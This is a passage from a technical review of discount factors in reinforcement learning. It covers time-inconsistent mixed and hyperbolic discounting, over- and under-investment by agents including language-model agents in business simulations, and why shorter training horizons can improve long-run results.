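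If the agent switches at step n, counting from zero, its discounted score is 1 − 0.5ⁿ and its long-run average is 2. The combined score is therefore 1.5 − 0.5ⁿ⁺¹. Switching at once scores 1, waiting one step scores 1.25 and waiting two scores 1.375. Each further delay raises the combined score toward 1.5, because it improves the discounted score and leaves the average unchanged. But an agent that never switches has an average of only 1 and a combined score of 1, so no policy reaches 1.5.

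The lack of an optimum matters little in practice, because switching at step 9 scores within 0.001 of the limit. An agent without a clock can also do well by switching at random. If it has a 1 per cent chance of switching at each step, its expected score is about 1.49, whereas the only two deterministic rules that ignore time, switching at once and never switching, both score 1. The risk is that an agent will recalculate at every step, always find one more delay worthwhile, and so never switch, even though it always intends to.

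### Sums of discounted rewards

Feinberg and Shwartz argue that a second discounted sum with γ close to 1 can usually replace the average and is easier to handle. In the example, replacing the average with a sum discounted at 0.99 does produce a best plan, which is to switch at step 6 for a score of about 1.444. A best plan exists because each step of delay now slightly reduces the sum discounted at 0.99.

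Their earlier paper, *Markov Decision Models with Weighted Discounted Criteria* (1994), gives the general results. Policies that ignore time can fall short of the best score by a fixed margin, even if they randomise and the task has finitely many states and actions. But every such task has an optimal policy that depends only on the state and the time, needs no randomness, and stops changing after a finite number of steps.

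Carmon (2007) outlines why in *Markov Decision Processes with General Discount Functions*. Adding time to the state turns the problem into an ordinary one with the largest discount factor, β₁. A reward with discount factor βₖ is multiplied by (βₖ/β₁)ⁿ at step n. These are the same changing weights Pitis later derived from his axioms, with γ* set to the largest factor. In the play and work example, work stays at 0.3, while play is worth 0.5 on the first day, 0.28 on the second and 0.15 on the third.

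The weights of the faster-fading rewards shrink towards zero. But in a finite task, any action that is suboptimal for the objective with the highest discount factor lowers that objective's value by at least some fixed amount. Eventually the other objectives cannot make up for this loss, and the agent picks only actions that are best for that objective. If several actions tie, the agent chooses between them using the objective with the next highest discount factor. In the play and work example, a day of play lowers the value of the work objective by 0.3, and play can add at most (5/9)ⁿ in total from day n onward. This bound guarantees that the agent works from day 3, counting from zero, though it actually starts on day 1.

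All this helps only an agent that tracks elapsed time and uses it to adjust the weights. In the switching example, the best plan at step 0 is to switch at step 6. An agent that restarts its discounting at step 6 faces the same calculation and again decides to wait six steps, so it never switches and scores 1 instead of 1.444. A language model can in principle tell how far it has got from the text so far, but training it on a fixed sum of two action values at every token still restarts the discounting each time.

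### Hyperbolic discounting

The same inconsistency can arise with only one kind of reward. Under hyperbolic discounting, a reward t steps away has weight 1/(1 + kt), where a larger k means more impatience. Fedus and colleagues cite many experiments in which humans, monkeys, rats and pigeons discount roughly in this way. For k = 1, the weight is an equal mixture of every discount factor from 0 to 1:

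∫₀¹ γᵗ dγ = 1/(1 + t)

Their example is a choice between $1 million now and $1.1 million tomorrow. With k = 1, tomorrow's offer is worth $0.55 million today, so the agent takes the $1 million. If both offers are delayed by a year, the agent prefers the larger one, because the weights of 1/366 and 1/367 are almost the same. The preference changes when the earlier payment is nine days away, so an agent that restarts its discounting each day will choose the larger sum a year ahead, then switch to the smaller one in the last nine days.

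*Beyond the Bellman Recursion* (2026) distinguishes two properties of discounting. Discounting is time-homogeneous if a reward's weight depends only on its delay, and multiplicative if the weights over successive periods multiply to give the weight over the whole span. Robert Strotz showed in 1955 that, among discount functions that depend only on delay, only the exponential one is time-consistent. Without time homogeneity, any positive discount function yields a consistent plan if the agent fixes its weights by calendar date at the start and keeps to them, but the agent must know the date.

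Fedus and colleagues take up an argument for hyperbolic agents by the biologist Peter Sozou, which treats discounting as a constant risk that the interaction ends. If the size of that risk is unknown and follows an exponential distribution, so that small risks are more likely than large ones, the chance of surviving t steps is exactly 1/(1 + kt).

That argument supports measuring delays from the original start time. An agent that has survived for a year has good evidence that the risk is low. With k = 1, its chance of surviving one more day is 366/367, so it should still wait for the $1.1 million. The agent that reverses its choice has restarted its discounting and ignored this evidence.

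Fedus and colleagues tested the idea in a task with a single decision, so restarting could do no harm. The agent picked one of several paths, where longer paths had larger rewards but longer exposure to an unknown risk. When the assumed distribution of risks was correct, hyperbolic values had a mean squared error of 0.002, compared with at least 0.566 for single discount factors. With a different distribution of risks, hyperbolic values were only slightly more accurate than the best single factor, with an error of 0.235 against 0.266. On Atari video games, their hyperbolic agent often beat a strong baseline, but so did a version that learned several horizons and acted on just one, so the hyperbolic choices do not explain the gain.

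Moghimi, Coache and Ku (2026), in *Decoupling Time and Risk*, object that this agent combines values in the same way at every step, and so isn't optimising any fixed objective. Their version shifts weight towards the larger discount factors as the episode goes on, following the rule from the theory of weighted sums. It outperformed the restarting version in 39 of 50 Atari games, with a median improvement of 18 per cent. Giving the restarting agent access to the time did not close the gap. The result shows that consistency can matter in large tasks, but the shift in weights also lengthens the agent's horizon later in the episode, which may account for part of the improvement. The comparison also used only three training runs per game.

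The result that the best policy eventually stops changing does not cover hyperbolic discounting, which mixes discount factors all the way up to 1 and so has no most patient component to dominate in the long run. Carmon also constructed a steadily falling discount function for which the best policy never stops changing, with weights of 0.45ⁿ, doubled at every sixth step. The agent repeatedly chooses between a two-step loop that gives a reward of 3 and a four-step loop that gives a reward of 4. Alternating between them forever earns a discounted total of 8.19, compared with 8.17 for always taking the long loop and 6.79 for always taking the short one.

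### Planning around one's later choices

*Markov Decision Processes with Time-Varying Geometric Discounting* (Gan, Hennes and colleagues, 2023) studies an agent whose discount factor changes from step to step. The agent can predict what it will do later but cannot bind itself to a plan. In one example, it can have a reward of 100 at step 3 or 110 at step 4. With a discount factor of 0.95, it prefers to wait, since 0.95 × 110 = 104.5. If the factor then drops to 0.75, the later reward is worth only 82.5, so the agent prefers the 100.

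They treat each time step as a separate player with its own discount factor. The solution is a subgame-perfect equilibrium, in which each player's action is best given what later players will do, from any state the agent might reach. In another of their examples, the first player has a discount factor of 0.1 and all later players have 0.8. Left to itself, the first player would stay where it is. But the next player would leave for a state with no immediate reward, so the first player instead takes an immediate reward of 4 and moves to a state that gives a reward of 3 at every step from then on. Neither discount factor alone would have led to this choice from the starting state.

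An equilibrium always exists, but finding it can take time exponential in the size of the problem description. Gan and colleagues proved that this is so even if the discount factor changes only once. It can take this long because the solution works backwards from the date of the change, which can be a billion steps away even if writing it takes only 30 binary digits. If the discount factor settles quickly, an approximate equilibrium is much easier to compute.

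Predicting later choices is useful only when today's action can restrict them, which it cannot in the play and work example. Each day's player gets 0.5 from playing and 0.3 from working, whatever the players on other days do, so the equilibrium is to play every day, which is the worst plan. Economists have found a milder version of this in saving. *The Design and Composition of Structural Causal Decision Processes* (2026) summarises David Laibson's work on quasi-hyperbolic discounting, where the weights are 1, βδ, βδ² and so on. People who discount this way save less than exponential discounters, even when they foresee their own later choices.

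Quasi-hyperbolic weights are a weighted sum of exponential weights with two different discount factors. A share 1 − β of each reward has γ = 0, so it counts only when the reward is immediate, and the remaining share β has γ = δ. A designer who adds an extra copy of the immediate reward to an ordinary discounted return therefore creates this kind of present bias, even though each component is exponential.

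### Putting more weight on later rewards

Some designers mix discount factors to make the agent more patient. *Delayed Geometric Discounts* (Jarboui and Akakzia, 2022) uses weights that rise with delay and then fall. In the simplest case, with two equal factors γ, a reward t steps away has weight (t + 1)γᵗ. At γ = 0.99, this weight peaks after about 99 steps, at 37 times the weight of an immediate reward.

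The aim is to stop the agent from settling for a nearby second-best reward. The mazes contain a reward of 1, a deceptive reward of 0.9 and a penalty of 1 for crossing certain areas. With a modest delay, policies that ignore time collected more reward on average than the ordinary discounted policy. With a large delay, training became unreliable, because improving the policy at one step no longer guarantees an improvement overall. A second algorithm, which was stable at all the delays tested, plans a finite number of time-dependent steps and then switches to an ordinary discounted policy with the largest factor, much as one would expect from the theory of weighted sums.

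When weights rise with delay, restarting them at each step can make an agent too patient. Suppose the agent can collect a single reward at any time, and it replans at each step using weights that peak 99 steps ahead. It will always prefer to collect the reward later, so it never collects it. This is too patient under any objective that gives the reward any value.

Chen and Allen (2025), in *Non-stationary and Varying-discounting Markov Decision Processes for Reinforcement Learning*, avoid restarting by attaching discount factors to particular times and transitions and learning a separate policy for each time step. Some factors may exceed 1, provided the total weight of future rewards stays bounded. In a small grid world, different discount schedules led the agent along different routes with the same rewards. The method makes the learning problem larger, since what the agent learns about a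 state at one time may not hold at another.

### When one discount factor is enough

The impossibility theorem applies only when the objectives have different discount factors. If they share one, a fixed weighted sum satisfies all the axioms. A designer who chooses both a per-step reward and a final reward can usually use the same discount factor for both, because they serve the same evaluation objective and don't have to be discounted at different rates.

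Discount factors that differ only between states are also harmless. *A Framework for Transforming Specifications in Reinforcement Learning* (2021) shows how to convert them into a single one. If the largest factor is 0.9 and one state has a factor of 0.5, the designer gives every action in that state a 44 per cent chance (1 − 0.5/0.9) of leading to a dead end with no further reward. This method fails for play and work, because a dead end that cuts off future play also cuts off future work.

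Giving both rewards the same discount factor changes what the agent values. If play and work both have γ = 0.9, the agent plays every day, because it still compares 0.5 with 0.3, and playing forever is now worth 5 instead of 1. Dividing the play reward by five brings that total back to 1, and the agent then works every day. By the original first-day sum, this scores 3.00, which is 0.20 less than playing once and then working, but it avoids the fall to 1.00 that comes from playing every day. The agent also doesn't need to track time or commit to a plan. No rescaling under a common factor can make the agent play once and then work, because the comparison between the two actions is the same every day.

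The axioms are more compelling when the discount factors belong to other people. Pitis gives the example of a household robot that serves a couple, Alice and Bob, who may not be equally patient. If they aren't, using the same discount factor for both would make the robot consistent but override at least one person's time preference. Pitis leaves open whether an objectively right time preference exists that could justify this.

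## When does an agent wait or invest too much?

An agent with a constant discount factor γ never reverses its plans, but it can still wait too long. Suppose a crop grows by a factor g at every step and the agent can cut it once, for a reward equal to its size. If the crop has size 1 now, cutting it after n steps is worth (γg)ⁿ. When γg is below 1, waiting lowers this value, so the agent cuts at once. When γg is above 1, waiting another step always raises it, so the agent never cuts and receives no reward.

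With g = 1.05, the agent's choice switches at γ = 1/1.05, or about 0.952. At γ = 0.95, γg is 0.9975 and the agent cuts immediately. At γ = 0.96, γg is 1.008 and the agent never cuts, although the effective horizon has only grown from 20 steps to 25. No best plan exists in that case, as with some mixed criteria, because waiting one more step always increases the discounted reward.

The switch is this abrupt because the growth rate and the discount rate are both constant. The general rule in *Why wait?* is to wait as long as the reward grows faster than discounting shrinks it. If the crop instead adds the same amount at every step, its growth rate falls as it gets larger, and the agent cuts after about 1/(1 − γ) steps. Moving γ from 0.95 to 0.96 then delays the harvest only from about step 20 to about step 25, so a small error in γ matters far less than it does when returns compound.

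The rule reverses for costs. If a debt grows by 3 per cent per step and γ = 0.95, delaying payment by one step multiplies its present cost by 1.03 × 0.95, or about 0.98. The agent therefore keeps postponing payment while the debt grows, and waits too long because it discounts the future too heavily.

### The risk of losing the crop

If the crop has a chance h of dying at each step, waiting one step multiplies its expected value by γg(1 − h). With γ = 0.98 and g = 1.05, waiting is worthwhile only if h is below about 2.8 per cent. If the true risk is 5 per cent, the product is 0.978 and the agent should cut at once. An agent that believes the risk is 1 per cent calculates 1.019, so it waits until the crop dies, which at the true risk is more likely than not to happen within 14 steps. An agent can easily make this mistake because a short training history may contain no losses. At a risk of 5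 per cent, a crop has a 36 per cent chance of surviving 20 steps.

A designer can also cause the opposite error by counting the risk twice. Suppose the designer sets γ = 0.95 to represent a 5 per cent risk of loss, but crops in the training environment already die at that rate. The agent then waits only if the crop grows by more than 10.8 per cent per step, when 5.3 per cent would be enough.

Using a single discount factor for risk means assuming that the risk is known exactly, as Fedus and colleagues point out. Suppose instead that h is equally likely to be zero or 10 per cent. At the average risk of 5 per cent, a plan to cut after 30 steps is worth 0.51, so cutting now, for 1, looks better. But half the time the crop is safe, and the plan's average value over the two cases is 1.23. An agent that replaces an uncertain risk with its average can therefore invest too little.

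### Long-run averages and deadlines

An agent that maximises its long-run average reward ignores any finite loss, because the loss is spread over an unlimited number of steps. Suppose an agent earns 1 per step but can give up all reward for 1,000 steps in order to earn 1.01 per step afterwards. Investing raises its long-run average to 1.01, and would do so even if the agent had to give up reward for a million steps. Making up the reward lost over 1,000 steps takes another 100,000 steps. If the designer judges the agent on 10,000 steps, investing yields 9,090 instead of 10,000.

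An agent with a deadline should stop investing before the end. A machine that costs 10 and returns 1 at every later step is worth buying only if more than 10 steps remain. If the agent can buy one machine at each of 50 steps, stopping when 10 steps remain earns a net 780, while buying to the end earns 725. An agent that can observe neither the time nor the number of machines it owns cannot tell when to stop, so its best fixed rule is to keep buying.

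*Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning* (Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues, 2017) shows how a hidden deadline also distorts learning. In the paper's grid, episodes last three steps, one goal is worth 50, another is worth 20, and every move costs 1. A Q-learning agent that could not observe the time left always walked towards the nearest goal, even when it was too far away to reach. Q-learning normally estimates a cell's value from that of the next cell, but it stops doing so when the episode ends. Because the agent could not tell whether a move was the last, it averaged the two cases and gave cells out of range some of the goal's value. By the paper's formula, a cell four moves from the larger goal would be worth about 12, although no episode is long enough to reach the goal from there. An agent with a separate set of values for each time step stayed where it was when it could reach neither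 goal.

Pardo and colleagues also gave the remaining time as an input to agents trained with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a widely used algorithm. This improved performance on several simulated robot tasks. One hopping robot learned to throw itself forward just before the deadline to gain distance, which makes sense only if nothing afterwards matters.

Often, however, designers impose a time limit only to give the agent more varied experience. If training treats that limit as the end of the task, the agent ignores any reward beyond it and becomes myopic. Pardo and colleagues corrected this by adding the discounted estimate of the last state's value to the final reward whenever an episode timed out. With this change, a hopper trained in 200-step episodes learned to keep going for at least a million steps.

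### Growth on average and ruin in almost every run

Expected return is an average over all possible runs, so a few enormous successes can outweigh failure in nearly all the others. *Ergodicity in reinforcement learning* (Baumann, Noorani and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a coin game whose rewards are not ergodic, meaning that the average across many runs differs from the average over time in a single long run.

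The agent starts with 100 and stakes a fraction of its wealth in each round. Heads adds 50 per cent of the stake and tails takes away 40 per cent. If the agent stakes everything, its expected wealth grows by 5 per cent per round. But one head and one tail multiply its wealth by 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9, so in a typical run its wealth shrinks by about 5 per cent per round. After two such rounds, the four equally likely results are 225, 90, 90 and 36. Their mean is 110.25, but only one of them is above 100.

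The gap widens with time. After 100 rounds, the mean and median wealth for different stakes are as follows.

| Share of wealth staked | Mean wealth | Median wealth |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100 | 100 |
| 25% | 346 | 186 |
| 50% | 1,181 | 100 |
| 75% | 3,970 | 15 |
| 100% | 13,150 | 0.5 |

An agent that maximises expected wealth stakes everything, and has a 14 per cent chance of being ahead after 100 rounds and about a 0.01 per cent chance after 1,000. Agents trained with PPO did better but still lost money. Whether staking everything is overinvestment depends on the evaluation objective. A designer who could pool results from an enormous number of independent agents might reasonably care about the mean, but a designer who relies on a single agent should not. Maximising the long-run average reward does not help, because that method also takes an expectation over runs.

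In Baumann and colleagues' other example, the error comes instead from myopia, because the agent looks only one trip ahead. A delivery robot can take a direct route, which earns 90 points but carries a 1 per cent risk of destruction, or a safe route, which earns 80 points. The direct route has the higher expected reward per trip, 89.1 points, but a destroyed robot makes no more deliveries. Over 23 trips or more, the safe route has the higher expected total, so an agent that maximises that total already chooses correctly.

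One remedy for the coin game is to reward changes in the logarithm of wealth. At full stake, heads then adds 0.41 and tails subtracts 0.51, so the bet loses on average. Baumann and colleagues describe a method that learns such a transformation from data. Another method adds an estimate of a single run's growth rate to the objective, and a third makes the agent face the same bet repeatedly within each training episode. All three improved on standard training in the coin game, but researchers have tried them only in simple environments. *Why wait?* derives a similar correction from risk aversion, in which volatility lowers the effective growth rate of a reward, so a risk-averse agent should collect it sooner.

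### Underinvestment in business simulations

Language-model agents that run simulated businesses more often invest too little than too much. In *Measuring and Teaching Language Model Agents to Act on Delayed Consequences*, Bansal, Schilbe and Barnes (2026) had models buy fresh produce for a wholesaler over 90 days. The cost of running out of stock is hard to see because sales records do not show the shoppers who left with nothing, and in some versions restaurants reduce their orders weeks after a short delivery. Across 859 runs, only three of 16 models earned more on average than a fixed buying rule, which made $6,412. All nine models studied in detail bought 5 to 42 per cent less than the rule, and runs that bought less earned less.

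This correlation does not prove that buying more would have helped, but the simulator can test this by replaying a run from any morning with one decision changed. Bansal and colleagues examined 50 cases in which two models had written, after a shortage, that they should restock. The models raised their orders in only eight. In replays with the orders described in those notes, the business gained 1.3 to 2.7 per cent of sales over the quarter.

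The models underinvested, but these results don't show that they give later profit too little weight. In 107 of the 136 cases where a model wrote down a demand forecast, it stocked less than 60 per cent of the demand it had forecast. This looks more like a failure to turn a forecast into an order than a preference for early profit.

Similar behaviour appears in other simulations, though with weaker controls. In Chen, Narasimhan and Liu's *CEO-Bench* (2026), models run a software startup for 500 days, with $1 million in starting cash and spending that often takes weeks to pay off. Claude Opus 4.7 repeatedly cut spending to protect its cash and finished its best run with about $71,000. Claude Fable 5 had the best run of any model, reaching $12.6 million, but a simple rule reached $15.8 million.

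But 25 of the 48 runs ended in bankruptcy, which can result from spending too much or investing too little. In a 50-day version, none of the models tested finished with more cash than it started with. Some may have paid for growth that could not earn back its cost within the 50 days, but the test does not distinguish this from poor management.

*YC-Bench* (He, Jain and colleagues, 2026) also found errors in both directions. Its simulated startup builds trust by working repeatedly for the same client, which can halve the work needed for later contracts. Most of the 12 models spread their contracts across clients and gained little from this trust. Others took on more contracts at once than their staff could finish, and missed deadlines.

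Individual runs in other papers show how delay can look sensible at each step. In the bargaining game of *SidConArena* (2026), an agent conserved resources, bought too few productive assets early, and had little capacity to score at the end. In *Can LLM Agents Be CFOs?* (2026), Qwen3.5-397B kept producing forecasts but put off raising money until its cash was nearly gone.

### Evidence of overinvestment

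Controlled evidence of over-patience is scarcer than evidence of myopia. None of these business simulations includes a replay showing that a language model would have earned more by investing less. Bansal and colleagues come closest. They trained an open model to beat the profit of earlier runs, and for the test they instructed it to protect every customer from shortages. The model kept paying about two and a half times the wholesale price for emergency supplies, even in quarters when shortages did not reduce later orders. They report that this lowered its profit in those quarters, but they base this on a comparison with a different model.

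In each of 100 rounds in *When AI Agents Compete for Jobs* (Chiu, Zhang and van der Schaar, 2025), an agent either bids for paid work or gives up that income to train a skill. The two models that earned the most, $727 and $703, trained in 2.9 and 1.9 per cent of rounds. The two that trained the most, in 13 and 12 per cent of rounds, earned $494 and $443, and the one that never trained earned $212. Some models may have trained too much and another too little, but the models also bid differently, so the figures do not establish how much training is best.

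Chiu and colleagues also found that agents trained more on average when pay depended on the quality of the work, although the size of the effect varied with the market's rules. Agents prompted to plan ahead trained in 25.3 per cent of rounds during recessions, compared with 8.9 per cent in normal times. This is sensible, because during a recession there is hardly any paid work to give up for training.

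The clearest numerical estimate of excessive patience comes from a study of financial advice. In *AI Financial Advice*, Choukhmane, de Silva and colleagues (2026) asked 1,000 US adults to write requests for help with saving and investing. They then simulated households that followed GPT-5.2's advice every year, and estimated which preferences would produce similar saving in a standard economic model. The best-fitting yearly discount factor was 1.034, so spending ten years from now would count about 40 per cent more than spending today. The estimates were 1.054 for Gemini 3 Flash and 1.032 for GPT-5.6 Terra. In retirement, more than 98 per cent of the withdrawals GPT-5.2 recommended were 4 per cent of assets or less, which left households with more unspent savings than is optimal in the economic model.

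The advice might be reasonable if people want to leave money to their heirs, or if they tend to save less than they are told to. The advice also depends on the prompt. The estimate fell to 0.990 when a structured prompt gave full financial details and explicitly mentioned lifetime planning. The higher estimate may therefore reflect rules of thumb, such as withdrawing 4 per cent a year, more than a stable preference for the future.

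An agent can also save too much even when its discount factor is right. Kaplowitz (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning and Consumption-Savings Behavior*, simulated households that use a form of Q-learning to learn how much to spend. All the households started with the correct values, which depend only on current wealth and income, but those with more unemployment in their past later saved more than others with the same wealth and income. Errors in their learned value estimates caused the difference, and such errors tend to be worse at high discount factors.

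## Why can training with a shorter horizon give better long-run results?

Errors in learned values tend to grow with the discount factor, so designers often train an agent with a lower discount factor than the one they evaluate it with. The agent then neglects some later rewards, but it can still collect more reward over the long run if it makes fewer mistakes about nearer rewards.

### Blackwell's threshold

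An agent that knows its task perfectly does not need this compromise. In 1962, David Blackwell proved that every task with finitely many states and actions has a threshold below 1, and planning with any discount factor between that threshold and 1 gives a policy that is optimal for the long-run average reward. Amit, Meir and Ciosek (2020), in *Discount Factor as a Regularizer in Reinforcement Learning*, contrast this result with the case of an agent that learns from limited data.

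Tessler and Mannor (2020) note in *Reward Tweaking* that a similar threshold applies to the undiscounted total in a task of fixed length. In the trap-jackpot fork, for example, the threshold is about 0.47.

The threshold can also be extremely close to 1. For the agent that could give up 1,000 steps of reward to earn 1 per cent more ever after, it is about 0.99999, an effective horizon of roughly 100,000 steps. The theorem also does not guarantee the behaviour the designer wants, because an agent that loiters for ever may well be maximising its long-run average reward. It does not cover the crop that grows without limit, because infinitely many possible sizes mean infinitely many states.

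### Overfitting to an inaccurate model

*The Dependence of Effective Planning Horizon on Model Accuracy* (Jiang, Kulesza and colleagues, 2015) studies an agent that does not know its environment. The agent estimates from data how its actions change the state, then plans as if this estimate were exact. It plans with a training discount factor γ, and the designer judges the plan in the real environment with a higher evaluation discount factor γₑ.

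A small example shows why a lower discount factor can help. Suppose action A gives 0.5 more immediate reward than action B, and each has an even chance of leading to a state that gives a reward of 1 on every later step. A is the better choice at any γ. The agent doesn't know the chances, so it tries each action ten times, and B happens to reach the good state six times and A five. At γ = 0.99 the good state is worth 99, so this chance difference of 0.1 adds 9.9 to B's estimated advantage and the agent picks B. At γ = 0.5 the good state is worth only 1, so the difference adds only 0.1 and the agent picks A. Over many such data sets, the agent would choose wrongly about 41 per cent of the time with γ = 0.99 and less than 1 per cent of the time with γ = 0.5.

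If B really succeeded 60 per cent of the time and A 50 per cent, the short horizon would be a serious mistake, because the agent with γ = 0.5 would usually take the extra 0.5 and give up 9.9.

Jiang and colleagues generalise the example by keeping the rewards fixed and considering every possible way in which actions could lead from state to state. They then count the policies that would be optimal in at least one of these environments. At γ = 0, the only such policy (unless rewards tie) takes the highest immediate reward in every state. Raising γ never removes a policy from the set. A policy that is optimal at some γ is also optimal at a higher γ in a slower version of the same environment, where each action has some chance of leaving the agent where it is, because the delays offset the higher γ.

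At a high enough γ, almost any policy could be optimal. With 10 states and 2 actions there are 1,024 policies, and at least 256 of them could be optimal as long as some states offer better rewards than others. The more policies that could be optimal, the more likely a poor one is to look best in the estimated model by luck. Statisticians call this overfitting, and it also happens when a very flexible curve follows the noise in a few data points.

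### The two-term bound

The loss is the most that the agent's policy can fall short of the best policy from any starting state, with both evaluated in the real environment at γₑ. Jiang and colleagues proved that, with probability at least 1 − δ,

loss ≤ R(γₑ − γ) / ((1 − γₑ)(1 − γ)) + (2R / (1 − γ)²) × √(ln(2SAΠ/δ) / 2n)

Here R is the largest possible reward, S and A are the numbers of states and actions, Π is the number of candidate policies at γ, and n is the number of samples of each action in each state. The theorem assumes that rewards are never negative and that the agent knows them, so it has to estimate only the transitions. A second version of the bound doesn't assume the rewards are known.

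The first term is the loss from neglecting later rewards. It equals R(Hₑ − H), where H = 1/(1 − γ) and Hₑ = 1/(1 − γₑ) are the effective horizons, so it falls steadily as the training horizon H grows and reaches zero when H = Hₑ.

The second term is the loss caused by the inaccurate model. It contains H² because each wrongly estimated transition leads to a state whose value can be as large as RH, and such errors accumulate over about H steps. The square root shrinks as n grows and rises slightly with the number of candidate policies.

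If R = 1 and e stands for the square root, the bound is Hₑ − H + 2H²e. With e held constant, the bound is smallest at H = 1/(4e). Because e is proportional to 1/√n, four times as much data doubles this horizon, until it reaches the designer's own horizon, Hₑ. The table shows this for 10 states, 2 actions, γₑ = 0.99 and δ = 0.05, counting all 1,024 policies as candidates.

| Samples of each action in each state | Best horizon (steps) | Best γ | Bound at best γ | Bound at γ = 0.99 |
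|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 3.0 | 0.67 | 98.5 | 1,650 |
| 10,000 | 9.6 | 0.90 | 95.2 | 522 |
| 100,000 | 30.3 | 0.967 | 84.8 | 165 |
| 1,000,000 | 95.8 | 0.9896 | 52.1 | 52.2 |

No policy can earn more than 100 here, so a guarantee that the loss is below 95 is not very useful. The bound explains why the best horizon gets longer with more data, but it is far too loose for choosing γ.

Experiments showed the same trend with much less data. Jiang and colleagues generated 1,000 random tasks of this size and gave the agent between 5 and 50 runs of ten steps each. In almost every task, the best training discount factor rose with the amount of data. On average it stayed below 0.65, an effective horizon of under three steps, although γₑ was 0.99. Such short horizons probably worked partly because each action moved the agent randomly to one of five possible states out of ten, so the effects of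 each choice faded quickly.

The same trade-off appears when the model is exact but the agent can simulate only some of the possible futures. In the RockSample benchmark, a search algorithm scored best at an intermediate depth, and the best depth increased as the number of simulated futures rose from 5,000 to 100,000.

To choose γ, Jiang and colleagues split the data into three parts, planned with each candidate γ using two of them, and evaluated the plan at γₑ on a model estimated from the third. They repeated this for each part and kept the γ with the best average. At every amount of data, the loss was close to that of the best fixed γ for that amount, whereas each fixed γ did badly at some amount. The method can still favour myopic policies when data are scarce, because a model estimated from few samples contains less randomness than the real environment.

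### Approximate values in Tetris

In a large task, the agent can't store a separate value for every state, so its estimates contain errors however much data it has. In *Biasing Approximate Dynamic Programming with a Lower Discount Factor*, Petrik and Scherrer found that a shorter horizon greatly improved results in Tetris. Every cleared line in Tetris counts equally, early or late, so the natural discount factor γ is 1. Their agent cleared about 4,000 lines per game when trained with γ = 1, and more than 20,000 with γ between 0.84 and 0.88, which gave it an effective horizon of only six to eight pieces.

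Petrik and Scherrer first tried to explain the improvement with standard worst-case bounds. The bound on approximation error grows with the cube of the effective horizon, much faster than the bound on the loss from neglecting later rewards. If the true discount factor is 0.9 and each round of learning adds an error of 1 per cent of the largest possible value, the sum of the two bounds is smallest at a training discount factor of about 0.8. But Petrik and Scherrer also showed that these bounds greatly exaggerate the error when the discount factor is close to 1, by up to 1,000 times at 0.999, so the bounds cannot account for the whole improvement.

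Their second explanation depends on the timing of rewards. A line has ten squares and a piece has four, so the agent clears a line only once every 2.5 pieces on average, while approximation errors arise at every step. Lowering γ reduces the weight of errors at all later steps, but it reduces the weight of rewards only at the steps where the agent clears a line. This explanation is plausible but incomplete, because for a true discount factor of 0.99 their calculation predicts a gain only if the approximation error is at least 40 per cent of the largest possible value.

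A short horizon can work in Tetris because rewards come at short, regular intervals. An agent that looks six to eight pieces ahead can expect to clear about three lines, and clearing lines soon also keeps the board low, which helps the agent survive. A short horizon would not help in a task where the only reward lies beyond it, which is consistent with the finding of Samiei and colleagues that sparser rewards call for longer horizons.

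### Discounting as regularisation

Amit and colleagues showed exactly what a lower discount factor does to temporal-difference learning, the family of methods that update a state's value from the next reward and the estimated value of the next state. The basic update moves V(s) by a fraction of the error r + γV(s′) − V(s). This error can be rewritten with the evaluation discount factor γₑ in place of γ:

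r + γV(s′) − V(s) = (γ/γₑ) × [(γₑ/γ)r + γₑV(s′) − V(s) − ((γₑ − γ)/γ)V(s)]

Apart from a change of scale in the rewards and the learning rate, the right-hand side is the ordinary update at γₑ plus a term that pulls V(s) towards zero. With γₑ = 0.99 and γ = 0.9, the pull is a tenth of the current estimate. The learner behaves as if it still had the long horizon but was penalised in proportion to the square of every value it estimates. Adding such a penalty to prevent overfitting is a common form of regularisation.

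A lower γ regularises a state's value only when the agent updates that value, so rarely visited states get little regularisation even though their estimates are the least reliable. Amit and colleagues predicted that a lower γ would help less when the data cover the states unevenly, and tests on 1,000 random four-by-four grids confirmed this.

In the tests, a lower γ also helped most when data were scarce and when the environment mixed slowly, so that the agent's location depended for a long time on where it had started. A short recording of a slowly mixing environment covers only part of it, which makes the estimates noisier. With plentiful or uneven data, or fast mixing, lowering γ helps less and is more likely to do net harm.

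Mixing also affects how much a short horizon harms long-run results. Amit and colleagues cite a 2001 result by Sham Kakade that discounting introduces less bias, judged by the long-run average, in environments that mix quickly. So fast mixing makes a short horizon both less harmful and less useful. *On Structural Properties of MDPs That Bound Loss Due to Shallow Planning* examines only the harm. It assumes an accurate model and identifies features of the rewards and transitions that limit how much an agent loses by planning less far ahead.

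A standard penalty on the size of the learned parameters also regularises. On the small grids, it worked about as well as a lower γ, and combining the two could work better than either. Amit and colleagues also trained simulated robots for at most 200,000 steps and scored them by undiscounted reward. Values of γ around 0.99 were best with the full 200,000 steps, and lower values generally did better with less data. The results varied so much between robots that the researchers recommend searching for the best γ in each task.

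### Replacement rewards

Tessler and Mannor tried to keep the stability of a short horizon without its myopia. They trained a simulated one-legged robot to hop using TD3, an algorithm in which one neural network learns to choose actions and others learn to estimate their values. They scored the robot by its total undiscounted reward in each episode of up to 1,000 steps.

Their method trains another neural network to produce a replacement reward. The method compares pairs of recorded episode segments of up to 100 steps and adjusts the replacement reward so that the segment with the higher total real reward also has the higher discounted total of replacement rewards. Meanwhile, TD3 trains on the replacement reward with its usual γ.

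A suitable replacement reward always exists if γ is above zero and the reward is allowed to depend on time, because dividing the reward at step t by γᵗ cancels the discounting. At γ = 0.97, this multiplies a reward at step 100 by about 21 and one at step 1,000 by about 17 trillion, so in a long task the method has to learn a more practical replacement.

| Training discount factor | TD3 alone, average score | With replacement rewards |
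|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 523 | 970 |
| 0.97 | 678 | 2,266 |
| 0.98 | 1,912 | 2,996 |
| 0.99 | 3,190 | 3,405 |
| 0.995 | 3,120 | 3,161 |
| 1 | 1,474 | 1,331 |

Without replacement rewards, TD3 scored highest at γ = 0.99, averaging about 3,200. Replacement rewards raised that average to about 3,400. Tessler and Mannor say TD3 fails above 0.99 and attribute this to noise in learning, but its score at 0.995 was still close to its best, and it clearly collapsed only at γ = 1. Replacement rewards did not prevent that collapse.

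The gain at 0.99 is also uncertain, because it rests on five training runs per method and the spreads of the scores overlap. The score more than tripled at 0.97, which is better evidence that changing the rewards can make up for a short horizon. These results all come from one robot and an algorithm from 2018, so the limit of about 0.99 may not apply to learning agents in general.

### Adding a forecast to a shorter horizon

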